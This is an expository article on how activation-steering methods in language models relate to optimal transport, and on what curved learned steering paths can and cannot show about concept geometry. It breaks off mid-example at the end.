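# What the shape of a learned activation transport map can and cannot reveal about concept geometry

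## Activations, steering and transport maps

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing what a language model writes. Before producing each new word, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Steering edits these numbers while the model runs, without changing the trained weights. Some recent methods use a learned flow, which gradually changes the numbers from their original values to ones the engineer prefers. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, so the edit traces a path through that space, often a curved one.

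Suppose a researcher trains a flow to make a model's answers more polite, sees the path bend, and concludes that politeness is curved inside the model. When is that a good inference? *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, May 2026) introduced FLAS (Flow-based Activation Steering) and found that its learned paths were curved, took several steps and varied from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. The paper concluded that earlier hypotheses about the geometry of activation space "might be incomplete". That is a weaker claim than saying that a particular concept is curved, but it also infers the geometry of the space from the shape of a path through it.

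### What steering edits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result to them. At any depth, a token's vector is the sum of its original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, whether in the residual stream or elsewhere inside a layer. In Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Jin and colleagues steered, a residual-stream activation has 2,560 numbers.

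The simplest way to steer is by difference in means. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, describe it for models that reason at too great a length. One collects a source set of activations from verbose reasoning and a target set from concise reasoning, then subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(target) − mean(source)

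While the model runs, one adds a multiple of v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The experimenter picks the strength α. Every activation gets the same push, wherever it started.

Picture the source and target activations as two clouds of points. With α = 1, adding v moves the centre of the source cloud to the centre of the target cloud but doesn't change its width or tilt. If the clouds have the same shape, this is enough to match them. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) compared toxic with non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B and found that the spreads differ. Part of the shifted cloud can then land where the model's own activations rarely fall, so the later layers have to process inputs unlike those in training. Steering is therefore described as moving one distribution onto another, because a good edit should reproduce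 the target's other properties as well as its average.

### Maps and couplings

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) uses this example to define a transport map, a function T that sends the sand at x to T(x) so that the moved sand exactly fills the ditch. In probability terms, if X follows the source distribution, then T(X) follows the target distribution.

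A small two-dimensional example is enough to illustrate most of what follows. Let the source be the points A = (0, 0) and B = (0, 1), and let the target be the points C = (2, 0) and D = (2, 1). Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), sends A to C and B to D, so difference-in-means steering is a transport map here. Sending A to D and B to C also produces the target points, so it is a transport map too.

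The two differ in their coupling, a joint distribution that specifies which source points go with which target points. A coupling can also split a point, for example by pairing A with C half the time and with D the other half, and doing the same for B. Chewi and colleagues call this the independent coupling. It always exists, but a map may not. If all the sand sits at 0 and the ditch has two equal holes at −1 and 1, no map can fill both, because a map sends each point to only one place. Optimal transport chooses the coupling with the lowest average cost. With squared distance as the cost, that coupling pairs A with C and B with D, at 4 per point against 5 for the crossed pairing.

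### Activation Transport

Two groups described steering in terms of transport in 2024. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues derived affine maps, which multiply the activation by a matrix and then add a vector. Their map matches the target's mean and covariance (its widths and tilt), and they noted that the same formula solves the transport problem when both clouds are Gaussian. Later that year, Rodríguez and colleagues made transport the general framework. They rewrote eight earlier steering methods, most of which add a fixed vector, as special cases of a linear map, and proposed their own method, Activation Transport (AcT).

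AcT is deliberately cheap. For a vector of 2,560 numbers a full matrix has about 6.5 million entries, and the method has to learn from a few hundred sentences. So AcT treats each coordinate separately. It averages the activations over the tokens of each sentence, which leaves one number per sentence for each coordinate. It sorts the source numbers, sorts the target numbers, pairs smallest with smallest and so on up, and fits a straight line through the pairs by least squares:

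T(a) = ωa + β, with ω = Σãb̃ / Σã² and β = mean(b) − ω · mean(a)

Here a is a source value, b is its partner in the target, and the tilde marks a value with its mean subtracted. The formula printed in the paper has Σb̃² in the denominator, apparently by mistake, since that slope does not minimise the stated error. If the source values are 3, 1 and 2 and the target values are 6, 2 and 4, sorting both sets gives the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the fitted line is T(a) = 2a. A mean shift would add 2 to every source value, giving 3, 4 and 5, which have the right average but too little spread.

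A strength λ between 0 and 1 then sets how much of the journey to make:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At λ = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at λ = 1 the map is applied in full. In the example, λ = ½ sends 3 to 4.5. The method fits the maps in layer order, rerunning the model with each layer's edits in place before fitting the next layer.

AcT's better fit made little difference to toxicity. AcT cut the share of toxic continuations from Gemma2-2B from 4.17% to 0.56%, and a version that only shifts the mean cut it to 0.54%. The results on Llama3-8B were also close, at 1.35% and 1.38%. The better fit mattered more clearly when Rodríguez and colleagues used the method to introduce a concept into the text. AcT worked best near a strength of λ = 1, which in theory applies the full map, while the mean shift needed about 2.5. So a map that matches the target distribution more closely need not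 change behaviour more, though it may make the strength easier to set.

AcT maps each coordinate with its own rising line. These lines can stretch and shift a cloud of activations, but they leave the correlation between any two coordinates unchanged, so AcT can match every coordinate's distribution and still miss the joint distribution. The choice of coordinates is also somewhat arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, which means that rotating the whole space, together with the weight matrices that connect to it, would not change the model's behavior. Fitting AcT in the residual stream after such a rotation would in general give a different map.

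### From maps to flows

A transport map specifies where each point ends up, but not the route it takes. A flow specifies both. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) builds a flow from a velocity field, a function u(x, t) that gives a direction and speed at every position x and time t. Each point moves from time 0 to time 1, and its velocity at every instant is the field's value at its current position and time. The flow is the resulting motion.

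Computers follow a velocity field in finite steps. The simplest procedure, the Euler method, splits the time into N equal steps of length 1/N and treats the velocity as constant within each:

new position = old position + (1/N) × u(old position, t)

In the four-point example, the constant field u = (2, 0) carries A to C and B to D along straight lines. The field u = (2, 2 − 4t) carries them to the same endpoints along arches, because it pushes every point upwards for the first half of the time and downwards for the second. A point that starts at A is at (1, 0.5) halfway through and reaches C at (2, 0). The Euler method is inaccurate here if its steps are too long. Starting from A, it ends at (2, 2) with one step, (2, 1) with two, (2, 0.5) with four and (2, 0.2) with ten, so with N equal steps it misses C by 2/N.

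Jin and colleagues observe that if the velocity is a fixed vector δ and the flow runs for a time α, the result is h + αδ, the formula for ordinary steering. A learned field can also push different activations in different directions, and change direction along the way. Li and colleagues used this flexibility to carry activations from verbose reasoning onto those from concise reasoning, and report that the steered activations matched the target distribution about 5.4 times better than under a linear baseline. *UniSteer* (2026) instead trains a flow from random Gaussian noise to the model's activations. FLAS learns its field from the text that the steered model should write, without a target set of activations.

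These methods replace AcT's straight lines with a learned flow, but the older approach is still in use. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) fits one affine map per coordinate, as AcT does, and changes only how much weight each example gets.

### Three things that can have a shape

AcT's formula moves the activation along a straight line as λ runs from 0 to 1, so a straight path is expected. A learned flow can bend, but the bend isn't necessarily a discovery about the model. "Shape" can refer to three different things here.

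The endpoint map is the function from starting points to finishing points. It may be a translation, as in difference-in-means steering, or affine, as in AcT, or nonlinear. The path between the endpoints may be straight or bent, and a point may travel along it at constant or varying speed. Under the field u = (4t, 0), for example, a point also goes from A to C in a straight line, but it starts from rest and speeds up. Speed matters in practice. Li and colleagues found zones between their two clouds where the learned velocities were so small that an activation starting there hardly moved.

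The third is the concept manifold, the curve or surface on which the model's activations lie as a concept's value varies. It exists before any steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The days lie in order around a loop.

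The shapes of the path, the manifold and the endpoint map can vary independently. The arch from A to C is a bent path, but its endpoint map is a translation. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one weekday to another both along the loop of weekdays and straight across its interior, so a bent path and a straight one joined the same two points on the same curved manifold. A curved manifold can also have an affine endpoint map. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a concept with value t whose activations lie on the helix (t, cos t, sin t). Shifting the first coordinate and rotating the other two is an affine map that raises t by the same amount everywhere on the helix.

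Jin and colleagues analysed the displacements and velocities of the FLAS flow in three ways. All three describe the paths of steered activations, and none fits a curve or surface to activations from the unsteered model. Yet Jin and colleagues also write that the analyses show how an intervention "traces on such a submanifold", meaning the low-dimensional surfaces on which other researchers believe activations lie. That claim needs further argument, because the path alone does not show that it lies on such a surface.

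## What it means for a concept to be linear or curved

The linear representation hypothesis is the best known of the hypotheses that a curved path might seem to contradict. Informally, it is the idea that a language model represents a high-level concept, such as politeness or the past tense, as a direction in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, and found that its meaning varied among them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it is a family of hypotheses. The name covers at least four claims, and an experiment can refute one without refuting the others.

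### Four claims under one name

The **constant displacement** claim is that when two texts differ only in the concept, the difference between their activations, h(with) − h(without), is roughly the same vector v for every such pair. Steering by difference in means relies on this. Pairs whose differences point in clearly different directions would refute it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use a looser version, in which the differences share a direction but can vary in length. Even that version failed for one of their 27 concepts, the relation of a thing to its part.

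Linear readout is the claim that some linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant (w·h + b), tracks the concept. The claim fails if the best probe's error on fresh activations stays above a tolerance fixed beforehand. The result can depend heavily on how one defines the concept. Lee and colleagues recount that probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello told black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, but told the player's own pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Even an accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information when it produces its output.

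**Sparse sums.** Here the activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary:

h = b + Σ xᵢWᵢ, with most of the xᵢ equal to zero

The claim that each activation is a sparse sum of directions from a dictionary can be refuted only if it limits the size of the dictionary and the number of directions one activation may use, because a large enough dictionary has a direction for every activation. A sparse sum can also fit curved structure. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to add modulo 53 and to reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. The network did the addition with two circles in its activations, which together form a doughnut-shaped surface. The researchers then fitted a dictionary of 28 directions. Six served the sparse list, and the other 22 covered the doughnut-shaped surface in patches.

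A concept may need more than one dimension and still be linear, if its activations lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace. The weekday loop in Llama 3.1 is a curve, but it meets this definition with k = 2 if it lies in a plane. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) similarly represents categorical concepts as polytopes, which are flat-faced solids in any number of dimensions. If the researcher chose k in advance, activations that don't fit in any k-dimensional subspace would refute the claim that a concept is linear in this sense. The seven weekday averages can't refute it with k = 6, because any seven points fit in six dimensions.

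Whether the linearity hypothesis can be refuted also depends on how many features it covers. One counterexample refutes the claim that all of a network's features are linear, but none can refute the claim that only some are, since a defender can reply that the feature tested wasn't one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to concern a single feature and to specify the model, the place in the model, and the set of texts.

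### The helix

Accurate readout doesn't guarantee successful steering, though a researcher who has found a good probe w will naturally try adding w to the activation. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* illustrates the difference with the helix from earlier, (t, cos t, sin t).

The probe w = (1, 0, 0) reads t off the helix exactly. Now try to raise t by π, which is half a turn. From t = 0 the activation has to go from (0, 1, 0) to (π, −1, 0), a displacement of (π, −2, 0). From t = π/2 the displacement is (π, 0, −2), and from t = π it is (π, 2, 0). No single vector does all three jobs. The average over a whole turn is (π, 0, 0), and adding that to (0, 1, 0) gives (π, 1, 0), a full diameter away from where the helix is at t = π. The probe still reads π there, so anyone who checked the edit with the probe alone would count it a success. (A whole turn is an exception.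 It takes the same displacement, (2π, 0, 0), from every starting point.)

Whether leaving the helix matters depends on which coordinates the later layers use. If they use only the first, adding (π, 0, 0) has exactly the intended effect. If they also use the other two, they receive a combination that no input produces. *A Phenomenology* reports a real curve of this kind in a model that controls a robot arm. As the wrist turns, the activations trace an open arc, and the direction that advances the angle depends on the current angle.

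Linear readout and linear steering don't imply each other. As an example of steering without readout, suppose that activations lie on a line, with the concept absent at 0, 2 and 4 and present at 1, 3 and 5. Adding 1 to any activation where the concept is absent switches it on, but no threshold separates the two groups, so no linear probe can read the concept.

Even when a concept has both a vector for reading it and a vector for adding it, the two may differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with the features *cat* and *happy*. Suppose each unit of *cat* adds (1, 0) to the activation and each unit of *happy* adds (1, 1), so that x units of *cat* and y of *happy* give h = (x + y, y). The probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read x and y perfectly. But adding the *cat* probe, (1, −1), to the activation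 raises *cat* by 2 and lowers *happy* by 1.

### Which changes of coordinates count

Yao and colleagues attribute this kind of problem to a missing part of the hypothesis. Two researchers could describe the same activations in different coordinates, so anyone making a claim about the representation should specify which changes of coordinates don't affect the claim.

Under the change h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed shift, a displacement v becomes Av, because the shift cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. A probe w must become A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w, to give the same readings (its constant adjusts to absorb the shift). If A doubles the first coordinate, the displacement (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), but the probe (1, 0) becomes (½, 0). A computer stores both as lists of the same length, so they are easy to confuse. Yao and colleagues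 prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into displacements respects every invertible matrix A, except the rule that sends every probe to zero. Converting between them requires an inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles. Adding a probe's weights to an activation therefore assumes a geometry, usually without stating it.

The paper arranges coordinate changes in three nested families, which mathematicians call groups because one can combine and undo their members:

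- **Isometries** are rotations, reflections and shifts, which preserve distances.
- **Similarities** also allow the whole space to grow or shrink by one factor. They preserve angles and ratios of distances.
- **Affine maps** allow any invertible matrix plus a shift. They preserve lines, flat subspaces and the way these intersect, but in general neither angles nor lengths.

A claim that survives all affine maps is stronger than one that survives only isometries, but fewer quantities can support it. Yao and colleagues went through the quantities that researchers commonly report and found the widest family that preserves each. Some of their entries are:

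| Quantity | Widest family that preserves it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and span of centred activations | Affine maps | Linear dependence |
| Whether one subspace contains another | Affine maps | How subspaces meet |
| Cosine, angle, orthogonality | Similarities | An inner product, up to scale |
| Leading principal subspace | Similarities | The ordering of directions by variance |
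| Intrinsic dimension | Similarities | Ratios of distances between neighbours |
| Norm and distance | Isometries | A fixed scale |
| Size of an intervention | Isometries | A fixed scale |

A single study can slip from one family to another. In studying why models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues used one difference in means in two ways. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and they removed the activations' component along it, where only its direction matters. Yao and colleagues accept both interventions but argue that the conclusion, a single refusal direction, is stronger than either one supports.

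### What survives along a path

The same test shows that whether a steered activation follows a straight path doesn't depend on the choice of affine coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates x → Ax + c takes the straight path a + sb, with s running from 0 to 1, to (Aa + c) + s(Ab), which is also straight. A bent path stays bent, because otherwise the inverse change, which is also affine, would bend a straight path.

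How much a path bends depends on the inner product used to measure lengths and angles. The earlier arch from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which peaks at a height of ½, starts at 45° to the horizontal. Its curvature at the top (the rate of turning per unit of length) is 1, and it is 1.15 times as long as the straight line between its ends. Multiplying the vertical coordinate by ten changes the starting angle to 84°, the curvature at the top to 10 and the length ratio to 5.2. Dividing it by ten instead gives 6°, 0.1 and 1.002. All three paths are bent, but a researcher who saw only the last would probably call it straight. Comparing how much two concepts' paths curve therefore requires naming the inner product.

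Linearity is fairly robust across models that give the same output probabilities. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, a linear property that holds in one such model holds in all of them.

A non-affine change of coordinates can straighten a curve. Subtracting cos x from the second coordinate and sin x from the third, where x is the first coordinate, turns the helix (t, cos t, sin t) into the straight line (t, 0, 0). If such changes count as mere redescription, calling a single concept's curve bent means little. There is a good case for treating affine coordinates as the natural ones, because a transformer's layers read activations mainly by multiplying them by matrices. But at least one non-linear alternative also has a serious argument behind it.

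At the last layer, the probability of the next word y is proportional to exp(h·γ_y), where γ_y is a vector that the model stores for that word. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, give each activation a second set of coordinates, the average of the word vectors weighted by these probabilities. A line in one set is generally a curve in the other. They then suppose that a concept has a perfect linear probe w, and look for the activation that reaches a chosen reading on the probe while disturbing the predicted probabilities as little as possible. (They measure the disturbance by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions.) Where such activations exist, they lie on a straight line in the averaged coordinates. In activation space they usually form a curve, because each small step Δh solves

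Cov(γ | h) Δh = εw

and the covariance of the word vectors on the left changes as the probabilities change. In tests on Gemma-3-4B, steering along an approximation to this curve disturbed unrelated words less than adding w did. The path bends although the probe is linear by assumption, so a curved steering path can be the better one without any failure of linear readout. The result covers only the last layer, though, and engineers often steer earlier ones.

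### Where in the model the activation sits

A researcher isn't entirely free to choose which coordinate changes count. Yao and colleagues point out that two different settings of a model's weights can compute the same function. A claim about that function must be true for both settings or for neither.

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, are the clearest case. Each head multiplies activations by one matrix to get queries and by another to get keys, and in the basic design it compares tokens only through dot products of queries with keys. If we double the first coordinate of every query and halve the first coordinate of every key, the model's output stays the same. But the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (½, 1) and (½, −1), which are about 127° apart. The angle between two keys therefore depends on which of many equivalent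 sets of weights the model has. Many models also rotate queries and keys to encode word order, which allows fewer such changes to the weights but still enough to alter the angles.

This rescaling changes nothing in the residual stream, so it is no reason to distrust angles there. Mackey and colleagues give a reason to take those angles seriously: in many models, the zero vector and Euclidean length both have a role in the computation. These models apply RMSNorm, which divides each residual-stream vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it, and the layers add their outputs to the stream. Rotating the whole stream preserves the zero vector and Euclidean length. Stretching one coordinate changes the sizes that RMSNorm divides by, and adjusting the neighbouring matrices generally cannot undo that.

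Training may also favour Euclidean geometry. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified model of next-word prediction. They found that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can make independent concepts almost orthogonal in the ordinary Euclidean sense, although the training objective doesn't require it.

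One could also object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that their geometry is a fact regardless of what other weights would have shown. Yao and colleagues agree, but they want evidence that the geometry recurs across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than that one run.

### The causal inner product

The best-developed alternative to the Euclidean inner product is the causal inner product of Park and colleagues, who also work at the last layer. Replacing every word vector γ_y with Aγ_y and every activation h with A⁻ᵀh leaves every product h·γ_y, and therefore every predicted probability, unchanged. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it can't determine an inner product.

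Park and colleagues therefore bring in a principle from outside, that concepts which can vary freely of one another should be orthogonal. Language and gender qualify, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* supply all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian don't, because a word can't make both changes at once. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept is uninformative about the other. From this they arrive at

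⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent recipe, which is to rescale the word vectors until their covariance is the identity matrix and then use the ordinary inner product. When A changes the coordinates, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ and the matrices cancel, so the causal inner product comes out the same.

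This inner product also turns probes into steering vectors. In the *cat* and *happy* example, one such inner product has the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying the *cat* probe (1, −1) by this matrix gives (1, 0), the vector *cat* adds to the activation, and multiplying the *happy* probe (0, 1) gives (1, 1). The two probes are orthogonal under this inner product.

The principle rules out most inner products but doesn't determine a single one. In d dimensions it leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues choose the most convenient values. The Euclidean inner product satisfies the principle only if the word vectors meet a special condition.

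The evidence for orthogonality is weaker than it looks. In LLaMA-2, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated causal inner product. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) found such orthogonality practically everywhere, including in places where it should not appear. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and Lee and colleagues add that the rescaling step can produce the same effect. The derivation also doesn't cover intermediate layers. For a path through one of those layers, Euclidean and causal geometry are both defensible starting points. The choice between them doesn't affect whether the path is straight, but it may change how far the path bends and which coupling optimal transport selects.

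### Sums of rays and curved pieces

So far a concept has been either linear or curved. Mackey and colleagues describe a hypothesis on which one activation contains both kinds:

h = Σ xᵢWᵢ + Σ pᵣ

The first sum is the sparse sum from before, with positive coefficients, so each direction contributes a ray, a half-line from the origin. In the second sum, each pᵣ is a point on a manifold of its own, such as a circle. All the pieces are nearly orthogonal to one another. Mackey and colleagues call this the weak linear representation hypothesis. (Lee and colleagues use "weak" differently, for the claim that some features are linear.)

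Local measurements can distinguish rays from circles. An activation on a ray points along the ray's tangent, while an activation on a circle centred at the origin is perpendicular to the circle's tangent at that point. Projecting an activation onto the tangent space of the surrounding activations should therefore keep the rays and remove the circles. In the small network with two tasks, this projection left the sparse list almost intact and reduced modular addition to chance. Mackey and colleagues treat the method as a heuristic because it may not remove other curved shapes as completely.

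If activations are built this way, a bent path doesn't show which piece caused the bend. For example, a flow might raise politeness along a ray while turning an unrelated piece around a circle, which would make the whole path a helix.

Representing each concept as a single direction doesn't guarantee straight paths between activations either. Suppose that every activation contains only one of two concepts, so that all activations lie on the ray through (1, 0) or the ray through (0, 1). The straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (½, ½), where no activation lies. A path that stays among the model's own activations has to follow one ray to the origin, turn at a right angle, and follow the other ray out.

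## What two sets of activations determine about the map between them

The paths so far have had known starts and ends, but in practice a researcher usually has two sets of activations, say from rude and polite answers, and has to work out which polite activation each rude one should become. The two sets alone can't determine this, however large they are.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives an example with a single number, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 without the concept and between 1 and 2 with it. The maps x → x + 1 and x → 2 − x both turn the first distribution into the second, but they send 0.8 to 1.8 and 1.2 respectively. More samples wouldn't distinguish the maps, because both produce exactly the same target distribution.

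In higher dimensions, many more maps carry one distribution to the other. Rotating a standard Gaussian about the origin, for example, leaves it unchanged. So if a map T carries the Gaussian to a target, rotating first and then applying T reaches the same target. The residual stream in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 dimensions, where specifying a rotation takes about 3.3 million numbers, and the two distributions constrain none of them.

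The map can also be nonlinear. In two dimensions, rotating each point of a rotationally symmetric cloud about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin turns straight lines through the centre into spirals but leaves the cloud unchanged. The same pair of distributions is therefore compatible with both a linear map and a very curved one.

### Motion that leaves the distribution unchanged

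A flow passes through a whole series of distributions on its way from source to target. One might hope that these would pin down the motion, even if the two ends don't. The continuity equation shows why they can't. If ρ(x, t) is the density of points at position x and time t, and v(x, t) is their velocity, then

∂ρ/∂t + div(ρv) = 0

The second term is the rate at which points leave a small region minus the rate at which they enter it. Under the equation, no points appear or vanish, so the density falls where more points leave than arrive.

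The velocity affects the density only through div(ρv). One can therefore add to v any field s with div(ρs) = 0, and the density stays the same at every moment. In two dimensions the field s = ω(−y, x) turns everything about the origin at the rate ω. For the standard Gaussian,

div(ρs) = ρ div s + s · ∇ρ = 0

The first term is zero because a rotation neither compresses nor spreads the points. The second is zero because the density changes only along the radius, while the points move perpendicular to the radius. So the distribution stays the same even though every point except the origin keeps moving in a circle.

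If the cloud's centre also moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0) between time 0 and time 1, the constant field (2, 0) produces this movement with straight paths. Adding a rotation about the moving centre, at one full turn per unit of time, makes each point wind once around the centre and finish where it would have finished without the rotation. The two flows have different paths but the same distribution at every moment and the same endpoint map, a translation by (2, 0), which is ordinary difference-in-means steering. If the cloud makes only half a turn, the distributions still agree at every moment, but the endpoint map becomes x → (2, 0) − x.

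So even if we knew how the cloud was distributed at every moment, we couldn't tell how individual points travel. A researcher who fits a flow to two sets of activations sees the cloud only at the start and the end.

### The cheapest map

Choosing one map requires an assumption from outside the data. Optimal transport supplies one, and Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that, under mild conditions, it picks out a single map. As Hütter and Rigollet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*, state the theorem, the source must have a density and both distributions must have a finite average squared length. Then exactly one coupling has the lowest average squared Euclidean distance, and it is a map of the form

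T(x) = ∇f(x)

where f is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function.

In one dimension, the gradient of a convex function is a function that never decreases, such as x + 1 but not 2 − x. In more dimensions, wherever T is smooth, its matrix of derivatives must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. Such a map can stretch or squeeze a small region along perpendicular axes but can't rotate the region, so the only rotation that qualifies is the identity.

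Activations may not meet the density requirement. Some researchers believe they lie on a thin curve or surface, in which case they have no density in the full space. For example, suppose the source is spread evenly along a vertical line segment, and the target consists of two copies of that segment, one a unit to the left and one a unit to the right, each with half the mass. The optimal coupling sends half the mass at each point left and half right. No map can split the mass at a point, so no map is optimal.

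When both distributions are Gaussian, with means m_a and m_b and covariances Σ_a and Σ_b, the optimal map has an explicit formula:

T(x) = m_b + A(x − m_a), with A = Σ_a^(−1/2) (Σ_a^(1/2) Σ_b Σ_a^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_a^(−1/2)

In one dimension A is just the ratio of the two standard deviations, σ_b/σ_a, a case that Rodríguez and colleagues quote when they introduce AcT. If the covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and the formula shrinks to

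T(x) = x + m_b − m_a

which is translation by the difference in means. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, then, optimal transport always recommends the simplest kind of steering. It would do so even if the model's own computation also turned the cloud around.

Brenier's theorem guarantees a unique optimal transport map, but it gives no reason to think that the model's concept follows that map. For example, Llama 3.1 represents the weekdays in a loop. If a researcher collects equal numbers of activations for all seven days and studies the concept "one day later", the target set also contains all seven days in equal numbers, so the two distributions are identical. The optimal map therefore leaves every activation where it is, while the concept moves each one a place around the loop.

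A record of which source activation belongs with which target activation would solve this problem. Researchers often have such a record, called a coupling, because they write each prompt in two versions. The coupling is information beyond the two sets of activations, and AcT's sorting step discards it.

### Why optimal paths are straight

Brenier's theorem concerns endpoints. In 2000 Jean-David Benamou and Brenier extended the problem to the paths between them. In the version that Hertrich, Chambolle and Delon (2025), in *On the Relation between Rectified Flows and Optimal Transport*, set out, one looks for the velocity field that minimises

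∫₀¹ E‖v(X_t, t)‖² dt

among all fields that satisfy the continuity equation and carry the source to the target. Here X_t is the position of a randomly chosen point at time t, and the quantity is the squared speed, averaged over points and over time. Call it the energy of the flow.

The lowest-energy path between any two points x and y is a straight line at constant speed. A point that goes from x to y in one unit of time has an average velocity of y − x, whatever route it takes, so its average squared speed is at least ‖y − x‖², and equals it only if the velocity never changes. The energy of the straight path is therefore exactly the squared distance that ordinary optimal transport minimises. The convexity of f ensures that no two of these paths cross at the same moment before the final time, which is necessary because a velocity field can have only one value at each point and time.

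The earlier examples show how much bending a path raises its energy. The constant field that carries (0, 0) to (2, 0) has an energy of 4, while the arch between the same points has an energy of 5⅓. The straight path that starts from rest and speeds up also has an energy of 5⅓. Translating a standard Gaussian cloud by (2, 0) while spinning it through a full turn takes an energy of about 83, compared with 4 without the spin. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove more generally that removing the part of a velocity field that circulates without changing the density never raises the energy.

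The exact optimal flow for squared Euclidean cost therefore has straight paths. A learned flow with curved paths either solves a different problem or solves this one imperfectly. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS for a different problem, with no penalty on distance or energy. Its curved paths are evidence that it is not a Euclidean optimal transport flow, but its training gave no reason to expect one.

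### Curves that come from the metric

Optimal paths are straight because the Euclidean length of a step is the same wherever the step is taken. A Riemannian metric lets that length vary with position. It assigns a matrix G(x) to each position x, and a small step dx from there has length √(dxᵀ G(x) dx). The shortest paths under this metric are called geodesics. If the transport cost is the squared geodesic distance, the optimal flow moves points along geodesics, which usually look curved in the original coordinates.

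Kapuśniak, Potaptchik and colleagues (2024), in *Metric Flow Matching for Smooth Interpolations on the Data Manifold*, use this to design curved flows on purpose. Flow matching trains a velocity field on the velocities of simple paths between paired points, and those paths are normally straight. Kapuśniak and colleagues first choose a metric that makes movement cheap near the data and expensive elsewhere. They then train a small network φ to bend each path:

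x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ + t(1 − t) φ_t(x₀, x₁)

The factor t(1 − t) is zero at both ends, so the correction moves the middle of the path but not its endpoints. The network learns the correction that makes the path as short as possible under the metric, and the flow is then trained on these paths. With the Euclidean metric, G = I, the geodesics are straight lines again. Kapuśniak and colleagues also prove that for any dataset one can construct a metric whose geodesics stay close to the data.

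That flexibility makes a curved path hard to interpret. Suppose the data lie on the upper half of a circle of radius 1, and the map moves a point from the left end to the right end along the path with the smallest weighted length. Each unit of length has weight 1 on the circle and weight k elsewhere. The arc then has weighted length π, and the straight line across has weighted length 2k. The path follows the arc if k is above about 1.57 and the straight line if k is below it. The researcher chooses k, so the same data can produce either path.

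A metric estimated from data can still capture something real. *Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric Modeling of Distributions* (2026) tests a learned metric on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Straight paths between two images of the same digit passed through ghostly overlays of both, while paths under the learned metric smoothly deformed one image into the other. The curve is informative here because anyone can judge whether the halfway image is a digit. Kapuśniak and colleagues have a comparable advantage when they apply their method to developing cells, which pass through actual intermediate states. A steered activation has no natural halfway state that would show which curve is right.

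### The metric also chooses the pairs

Besides affecting the route, the metric can change which target each source point goes to, and a constant metric is enough to do this. Suppose two source points are at opposite corners of a unit square, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and two target points are at the other corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The source points can both move horizontally, so that (0, 0) goes to (1, 0) and (1, 1) goes to (0, 1), or they can both move vertically. Every move has a squared length of 1, so the two pairings tie.

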